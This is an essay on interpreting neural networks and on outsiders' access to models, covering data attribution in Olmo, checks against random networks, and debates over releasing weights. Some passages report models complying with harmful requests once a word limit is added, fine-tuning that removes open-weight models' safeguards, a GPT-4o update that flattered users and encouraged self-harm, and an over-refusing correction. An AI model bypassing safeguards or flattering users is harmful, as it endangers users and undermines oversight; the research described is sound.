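| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| After DPO without the top 5% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| After DPO with the corrected objective | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
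| Olmo 3.1 32B before DPO | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| After DPO without the top 5% | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| After DPO with the corrected objective | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

With the flagged pairs removed, both models gave fewer harmful responses than before DPO. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs were a cause of the problem, and it means the remaining pairs must on balance have strengthened refusals. Goodfire describes the result as an improvement in both safety and performance, which fits the accuracy figures. But the corrected objective made the smaller model refuse about a fifth of harmless requests, twice as many as before DPO.

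An outsider with only the final weights could have measured how often Olmo complies with harmful requests, and perhaps found the direction v, but couldn't have found the pairs or repeated the training with those pairs removed. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 (2026) that because the whole pipeline is reproducible, the team could change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints.

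### When removing the examples didn't help

The same method also found a much odder group of prompts, which asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses wrote the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to write such stories, and its average score for the typical elements of the genre rose from 3.26 to 3.87. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the whole group from the data, the score was no lower, at 3.91.

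The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the previous training stage. They suspect that the model learned the genre there and that other preference pairs then strengthened it. That would explain why removing the flagged pairs made no difference, even though they matched the behaviour perfectly.

Invented web links were almost as hard to remove. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the model produced 37 broken links before DPO and 412 after it. After the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, the model still produced 354 broken links. Flattery in answers to confused physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the best correction reduced it only to 1.80.

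Many pairs concerned refusals, and one direction in the activations captured most of what mattered. The other behaviours were rarer and harder to separate from things the model should keep doing, such as being polite or naming sources. In each case, the researchers could learn that their explanation was incomplete only because they could retrain the model.

### Test questions in disguise

Training data can also change what a test score means. Developers usually search their data for copies of test questions and delete them, but a paraphrase can get through. "Ann has 12 apples and gives away a third" is the same problem as "A third of Ben's 12 pears went to a friend", although they share few words.

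*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, despite Ai2's strong efforts to remove them. To see whether the duplicates matter, the researchers fine-tuned models on paraphrased benchmark questions and tested them on other questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points. Accuracy on a control benchmark didn't change, so the models had become better at MuSR but not at reasoning in general. When the researchers used a set of simple programming problems instead, accuracy also rose on another programming test.

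These experiments show what effect duplicates can have, but not how many of Olmo 3's own points came from them. Still, an outsider with only the weights could easily have mistaken that effect for a skill.

Ai2 lists other studies that used the release, including one on demographic bias in clinical applications and one on whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. It argues that all of them needed a fully open model. The search for paraphrases clearly did, but the need is less obvious for the bias study, since outside analysts have measured bias in models such as Llama using only the weights. Ai2 also has an interest in making the claim.

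### What checkpoints add

Some networks have no fixed dataset to search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned from games against itself, so each version of the network helped to produce the training data for the next. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied checkpoints from throughout its training. They used probes to find when, and in which layers, the network began to represent human chess concepts. They also measured which concepts best predicted its evaluation of a position. The value of the pieces mattered early in training, and subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later. The piece values it learned settled close to those in chess books.

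Outsiders couldn't repeat this study because DeepMind hasn't published the checkpoints. The order in which the concepts appeared doesn't show which games led the network to protect its king.

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI gave outsiders a much better chance of tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data by releasing Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each. All the models were trained on text in a known order, so an analyst could look up what text a model was trained on between any two checkpoints. The Pythia team also went back to a checkpoint late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test.

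Researchers have since done the same with Olmo. According to Ai2, Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues restarted training from early, middle and late checkpoints and added new facts to the training text. They could then watch the model learn each fact and later forget it. Nobody could see this in a finished model, where a forgotten fact looks the same as one the model never learned.

Two checkpoints can be enough to trace a behaviour to a training stage, if one was saved before that stage and the other after it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2 7B just before and just after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message that spreads false information about a competitor. When the request also set a limit of 50 words, the earlier version still refused but the later one complied. Other instructions about style or format had the same effect,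 so something in the preference data evidently caused the change.

To find it, they took 150 prompts on which the two versions differed and computed the average difference between the activations for the two responses. They then computed the same difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the chosen response became the rejected one, reduced it by 78 per cent. The second result is especially convincing because the training text stayed the same and only the labels changed.

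They also traced the problem to the language models that had written the responses in this dataset. There were twenty, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent.

### Data too large to read

Sceptics can object that a dataset too large for anyone to read explains nothing. Olmo 3's main training data, Dolma 3, has about 1.26 billion documents, which would take 40 years to get through at one second each, without sleep. Lillicrap and Kording's worry about trained networks seems to apply here too, because explaining a network by its training data may just replace billions of unreadable weights with an unreadable collection of documents.

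But documents have an advantage over weights because people know how to search them. Infini-gram, a search engine that Ai2 offers for very large bodies of text, uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All the places where "to be or not" occurs are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. A trillion positions take about 40 halvings. Ai2 mentions a study that used infini-gram with Olmo 3 to investigate how models reason about the names of drugs.

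Ai2's OlmoTrace, released in 2025, applies the same index to a model's answers. It finds long stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. A user who sees a surprising claim can check whether the matching text comes from an encyclopedia or a joke.

However, a matching document isn't necessarily a cause. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, thousands of documents may match, and deleting any one wouldn't change the model's answer. The pond stories matched very closely, but that alone doesn't show they were the cause.

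A search of the training text can also miss the cause of a behaviour. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards for such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Outsiders could count the mentions, but searching the original training text wouldn't have revealed the reward. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to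 prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

Influence functions come closer to identifying causes than a text search does, because they estimate how much a training document changed the model's error on a particular question. Partway through training, the delivery network's first unit computed max(0, x1 − 0.8·x2), and one step on the pair (7, 4) moved the weight from −0.8 to −0.864. On another pair, (9, 5), the right answer is 4 and the network gave 5 before the step, a squared error of 1. The slope of this error with respect to the weight is 2 × 1 × 5 = 10, so the step should change the error by about 10 × (−0.064) = −0.64. The actual change is −0.54. The estimate is rough, but it needs no retraining. Influence functions for large models apply the same reasoning to the finished network, with a correction for how the weights affect one another.

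Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty traced Olmo 3's answers to kinds of writing in its training data. They sampled 5.68 million documents from Dolma 3, less than half a per cent of the total, covering all 576 of its categories. The model's answers on a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. Its answers to social-science questions, like its answers to science questions, depended more on technical and explanatory writing.

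They then checked the estimates by making the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports their account, though making a finished model unlearn a document isn't the same as training one without it. Repeating the main stage of training without those documents would be a cleaner test, but it would cost far more than most outside researchers can afford.

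Retraining takes less compute for the later stages, but the comparison with random removal still matters because two training runs can differ by chance. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of this kind on 25,000 of Olmo's fine-tuning examples. The researchers used probes, a language model as judge and methods based on Goodfire's to score every example for how likely it was to contribute to each of several behaviours. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and compared the result with removing the same kind of examples at random. The filtering worked much less well than one would expect.

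## How an outside analyst can tell whether an explanation is right

A wrong explanation of a network's inner workings can fit everything the analyst has seen, so explanations need comparisons, as the filtering of Olmo's training data did.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to behaviour if it predicts the network's output for every input. It is also faithful to mechanism if the steps it describes are the ones the network carries out. For the delivery network with two hidden units, "the larger input minus the smaller" and "the sum of two one-sided differences" are both faithful to behaviour, since they give the same result for every pair of inputs.

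The activations show that only the account with two one-sided differences describes the network's mechanism. The hidden units hold 3 and 0 on both (7, 4) and (17, 14). The larger input is 7 in one case and 17 in the other, so nobody could recover it from the hidden units, and the network never computes it.

The difference matters to anyone who edits a network, as the attempt to stop penalising early deliveries showed. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is but pay less attention to whether it matches the mechanism. This rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

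### Many explanations for one network

Several incompatible explanations may pass the same strict set of tests, in which case the evidence doesn't show which one is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine a single value for it, and some researchers now use the same word for explanations.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

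They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might carry it out. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they patched an intermediate result from another input into both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

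Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because they count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection, and count the same algorithm twice if it appears in two places. But two different algorithms can also pass the same causal test, which is a real problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Networks that must use their units for many tasks may allow fewer competing explanations. The team accepts that large language models could be different, but thinks anyone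 who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Redundancy is one source of the ambiguity. Suppose two units, a and b, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network works with a alone and with b alone, so "a does the job" and "b does the job" both pass the test for circuits. They are also equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a case like this and concludes that disabling single components resolves the ambiguity. If a did the job alone, disabling it would ruin the output. But only disabling both units changes the output, so the correct explanation must include both.

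Some philosophers and researchers reply that a useful explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. Somebody planning a crude intervention needs less detail than somebody who must guarantee a network's performance.

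Networks learn a variety of algorithms for simple arithmetic, but *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) extracts concepts from networks trained on nuclear data, and these concepts match what physicists know about nuclei. Such concepts are useful whether or not another network would represent them the same way.

This reply seems right as long as the rival explanations agree on whatever the user cares about. If they predict different results for a planned repair, they aren't equally useful, and an analyst can choose between them by trying the repair on a copy of the network. Choosing is harder when the explanations differ only on rare inputs that nobody has thought of testing. *Dead Salmons* recommends that analysts then report every explanation that fits, instead of just the one their method happened to find.

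### Networks that have learned nothing

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many places without allowing for the number of tests. Similarly, if an analyst checks 1,000 neurons against an unrelated label and accepts any result that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time, about 50 neurons will pass.

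An analyst can check an explanation by applying the same method to an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if the method produces an equally good explanation for it, the original explanation isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this comparison for saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Rudin criticised. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. With a method called guided backpropagation, the map for a photograph of a bird stayed the same even when no trained weights were left, so it couldn't show what the network had learned about birds. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines without a trained network.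 The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score, did change with the new weights.

Another method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is always 0, and the shape of a white digit on a black background stays visible in the map whatever the network's weights are. With random weights, the maps still looked reasonable, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against an answer, no longer matched those from the trained network. People judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

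Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

However, the result of such a check depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a map that outlines the bird looks sensible whether or not the network has been trained. So if a method fails the check, the analyst shouldn't rely on it for those pictures, but it may still be useful for others.

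Sparse autoencoders can fail in a similar way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained network. The difference was larger for the smallest model.

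This is probably because even a random network starts from the same numbers each time it reads the same word. So it can have a feature that is active on "cat" without learning anything, and such a feature is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance.

They did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over words, using the entropy

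−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each word. A feature that is active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random ones, it tended to stay low.

*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The analyst applies the same method to several random copies and calculates

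p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. One experiment with 100 random copies used probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers.

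The other layers may still contain that information, because much of it is already present in the words and a random network passes it on. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one separates what training added from what was there at the start. The chess network's probe for the third move did well by this standard, far outperforming its untrained control. Other controls served the same purpose, including Goworek and colleagues' shuffled weights and the random directions in the BERT study.

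### Predictions and interventions

Comparing a network with random copies can show that a pattern comes from training, but not that the analyst has explained it correctly. A better test of that is to predict what the network will do on inputs that played no part in forming the explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much the explanation helps people do this:

usefulness = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

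If people predict a network's loan decisions correctly 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 83 per cent of the time with one, the explanation has added only three percentage points, and reporting the 83 per cent alone would make it sound much better.

Testing an explanation on new inputs can show that it fits only the examples it came from, provided the new inputs differ enough from those examples. More pairs of positive numbers, for instance, would never have exposed the rival delivery network. The most convincing predictions are ones nobody would make without the explanation, such as Gao and colleagues' prediction that a long list would make a network close too few brackets. Barez and colleagues also recommend rewording the inputs and repeating the analysis with a different seed. If changing only that seed changes the explanation, the explanation may describe the analysis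 more than the network.

To separate two mechanisms that always give the same answer, the analyst has to intervene. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components S, where M is a measure of performance:

necessity = 1 − M(S disabled) / M(whole network)

sufficiency = M(everything except S disabled) / M(whole network)

Suppose a network answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, 20 per cent with S disabled, and 72 per cent with only S working. Then S has a necessity of 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 and a sufficiency of 72/80 = 0.9. These scores mean little until the analyst compares them with those of randomly chosen components of the same size. Either score alone would be misleading in the network with two redundant units, where unit a has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

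Patching can mislead as well, by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this, in which critics said that the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the network. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since an explanation can let people predict and control a network without matching its mechanism.

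### A chip that engineers understand

A method is easier to judge on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to such a system, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves a number or does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The reconstruction was good enough to simulate the chip running games, so Jonas and Kording could record and change anything in the simulation. They studied the simulated chip while it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

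"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and have no special connection to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

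Some of the checks recommended for neural networks would not detect this mistake. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the share of a component's total effect that falls on the behaviour in question. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong has a necessity of 1 for that game and a specificity of 1 among the three games tested. It gets perfect scores because the comparison covers only three games, each of which uses many of the chip's functions at once.

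The other methods also found patterns:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
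| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the influence in the other direction |
| Summarising all activity in six signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | How the chip uses them to compute |

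Several of these findings are true. The clock matters, and the registers do influence the accumulator. But the methods didn't reveal the hierarchy of instructions, adders and gates that engineering students learn, even though Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and as much data as they wanted.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" argues that better experiments would have helped explain the chip, such as disabling transistors while it repeated a single operation. Better theories would have helped even more, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Alex solved Jane Street's puzzle in much the same way, by guessing that the network contained a standard hash function.

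Jonas and Kording stress that a chip differs from a brain. It also differs from a trained network, because people designed it in separate modules. Their experiments covered only the start of three games, so they don't show that the methods would fail with better inputs. But ablation and probing closely resemble the methods they used, and an analyst who ablates a neuron and names it after the one task that fails may be repeating the mistake of calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game fails without it.

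### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides test cases that look more like the networks analysts want to explain. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable in the program its own slots in the activations. Attention heads carry out the steps that combine information from different positions in the text, and the layers between them carry out the other steps.

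One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The network has 14 slots, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

An analyst can use this network to check a probe. A probe could detect whether a letter is x before the layer that marks it, because the input slots already contain that information. But the attention head reads the mark, not the input slot. An analyst who concluded from the probe that the head uses the earlier copy would be wrong, and could discover the error with Tracr.

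Compiled networks use more slots than they need, so Lindner and colleagues also trained some of them to work with fewer. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same activations. Their average similarity to the original activations was only about 0.8, where 1 means that two lists of activations point in the same direction. The original network marked each number's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Although the network's behaviour had hardly changed, even the people who had compiled it could no longer use the program as an exact description of its mechanism.

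An obvious objection to Tracr is that trained networks rarely give each variable its own slots, and most of their weights aren't zero. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn Tracr's weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same job as the originals. The model relied on the simple form of compiled weights, so its success is little evidence that the method would work on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues accept the objection and describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

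*InterpBench* (2024) is a set of 86 transformers that its creators trained to contain known circuits. In their comparison, an automatic method called ACDC found the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, an older method, and about as well as a version of edge attribution patching. They argue that a method that fails on these networks won't be faithful on the most advanced language models. That is plausible but not certain, because a method might fail on an artificial network for a reason that doesn't arise in ordinary ones. Models with planted flaws are often more realistic, but the experimenters usually know only what behaviour they put in, not how the network produces it.

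### What an outsider can check alone

An outsider can run most of these checks without help if the weights are public:

| Check | Error it can catch | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs on new inputs | The explanation fits only the examples it came from | Query access and suitable inputs |
| Repeating the analysis on random copies | The method finds patterns that don't come from training | Architecture, and preferably the trained weights to set the scale |
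| Ablation and patching | The explanation predicts the outputs but gets the mechanism wrong | Weights and suitable inputs |
| Repeating the analysis with other seeds or wording | The result depends on chance or on small choices | The same access as the original analysis |
| Trying the method on a known system | The method doesn't find mechanisms reliably | Public test networks, or a compiler such as Tracr |
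| Training a copy on shuffled labels | The explanation doesn't depend on what the labels taught the network | Training data and method |
| Comparing with the real starting weights or early checkpoints | Structure from before training, or from early in it, looks like a later result | Copies that the original authors saved |

An analyst can easily make a copy of the network with random weights, but those weights differ from the ones the network had before training. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. They could also test Pythia's real starting weights, but only because its developers had published them. On several measures, the random copies resembled the trained network more closely than the real starting weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. An outsider who has only one of these controls could therefore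 over- or underestimate what training added.

Suitable inputs for testing an explanation are often harder to get than the network's weights. For example, only a bank knows who applies for its loans, and unless it shares that information, nobody outside can tell whether an explanation of its loan network holds for those people.

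## The original authors as informants and gatekeepers

A network's original authors are informants because they know things about it that aren't in any file. They are also gatekeepers, because they decide who may study the network, which parts those people may see, and sometimes what those people may publish.

### What only the authors know

Authors know how they coded the inputs. Suppose an analyst sees that the delivery network often receives a 0 for the actual delivery day. For a parcel promised on day 7, the output is then |7 − 0| = 7, so the network seems to penalize suppliers for delivering a week early. The weights don't distinguish lost parcels from early ones, but whoever prepared the records could explain that 0 means the parcel never arrived.

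The original authors also know about the runs that failed. Suppose only one in ten runs of a training method produces a network that plans. A team that trains 20 networks has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that plans, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If the team reports only that one, readers may think planning is the normal result.

A short answer from the authors can save an outsider a lot of work. The team that copied DeepMind's Sokoban network learned from the original authors that some of the published numbers were typos, and Jane Street told Alex that the bug in its puzzle was an accident. Such knowledge is easily lost. For example, Sandmann and colleagues cited a message on a chat server to explain Leela's unusual rescaling.

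Authors can say what they intended and what they did, but they may not know what their network learned. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT but missed its code for "mine" and "yours", which Nanda, who wasn't on their team, later found. Authors may also prefer not to mention an embarrassing mistake. It seems best to treat their testimony as a hypothesis and test something it predicts. For example, if they say that a 0 in the data means a lost parcel, the records with a 0 shouldn't contain a recipient's signature.

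### The argument for sharing

The usual argument for sharing is that authors who make claims about a network should share it, because other people need to check those claims and can't do so without the network.

Few people reject the first premise, since authors can overlook their own mistakes and often gain from a good result. Whether the second holds depends on the claim being checked. Querying the network is enough to check an error rate but not an explanation of how the network works, and for a claim about a training method, the code and data matter more than the final weights. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify, because they show only that someone independent needs access, not that everyone does. The argument also leaves out the possible downsides of sharing.

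These gaps mattered in a dispute over breast screening. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their network read mammograms better than the doctors who had first read them. On American images, its rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. On British images, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The team did not publish the network or the training code, and said the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

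That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that nobody could reproduce the work from the published description, which left out important training settings. They pointed out that researchers have standard ways of packaging software with the other software it depends on, and that private patient data is no reason to withhold code. McKinney and colleagues replied by publishing more of the settings. They said they didn't own the patients' data, and that releasing a possible medical device without regulatory oversight was risky. They thought skilled researchers could build on their description.

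The extra settings helped with one of the two disputed claims by making it easier to test the method by training another network. But a retrained copy might read mammograms better or worse than Google's, so it couldn't confirm the published error rates. An independent hospital could have checked those rates without the code or the weights, by sending its own mammograms to Google and comparing the network's answers with later diagnoses. The worry about medical devices is a good reason not to give the network to every clinic, but a much weaker reason to refuse a supervised test.

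The second dispute concerned AlphaFold 3, a network from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the steps that a computer can't run, but without the code. Scientists could use the network through a website, which limited daily predictions and offered only a fixed list of small molecules. One of the paper's main claims was that the network could predict how drug-like molecules bind. The best test would have been to query it about new drug candidates, which outsiders couldn't do.

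More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. *Nature*'s editors answered that private companies fund most of the world's research and that journals should work with them to get more of it published. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. It gives the weights only to academic researchers whose applications it approves. Its terms forbid commercial use and forbid training a similar network on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

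By then others had built their own versions. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, with code and weights that anyone could use for any purpose. The outline was evidently good enough to work from, so withholding the code protected DeepMind for only a few months. It did more to hinder people who wanted to check AlphaFold 3 itself.

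### Reasons to withhold a model

The most serious objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

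People who have those copies can also change them. A company that runs its own model can put filters around it and watch for misuse, but anybody with the weights can switch off the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues say people have already done this to thousands of open-weight language models. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make it laborious.

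Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. In an October 2026 experiment, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. The model did this for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

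This objection is strong for general-purpose models with dangerous abilities but hardly applies to a network that pushes boxes around a grid. Developers can reduce the danger before release, for instance by filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data. One method that Casper and colleagues describe greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But another group found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with limited access, so they can change their minds if problems appear.

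Openness has safety benefits too. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, outsiders could do safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best of the time. Anyone who counts only the harm from releasing weights will miss the faults that outsiders find in the model.

Authors may also have no right to share their training data. Patients agreed to a scan but not to its publication, and writers may own the text that a language model learned from. A developer can plan for full release from the start, as Ai2 did, but that doesn't help with data collected under other terms. Authors can still describe such data, run tests on it for others, or let analysts work with it in a secure environment. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they think such tools must become more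 efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

Finally, models are expensive, and a company that publishes one gives competitors what it paid to develop. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies routinely show secrets, under contract, to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories. Cost is therefore a better reason to choose carefully who sees the model than to refuse everyone. A company can also let outsiders use white-box tools without giving them the weights, by running the tools on its own computers and returning the results. Charnock and colleagues concede that some risk remains, because a person who reviews several companies may carry ideas from one to another.

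### Letting a few people in

Anthropic and OpenAI chose a middle course in autumn 2026, when they let small outside teams work inside their companies. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised such "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators see the information and publish evidence and conclusions.

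The first team at Anthropic comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

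The exception for architecture matters for explanation because nobody can trace a computation through a network without knowing how its parts connect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it, though it fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team can't discuss its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

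In an earlier review at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year before. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

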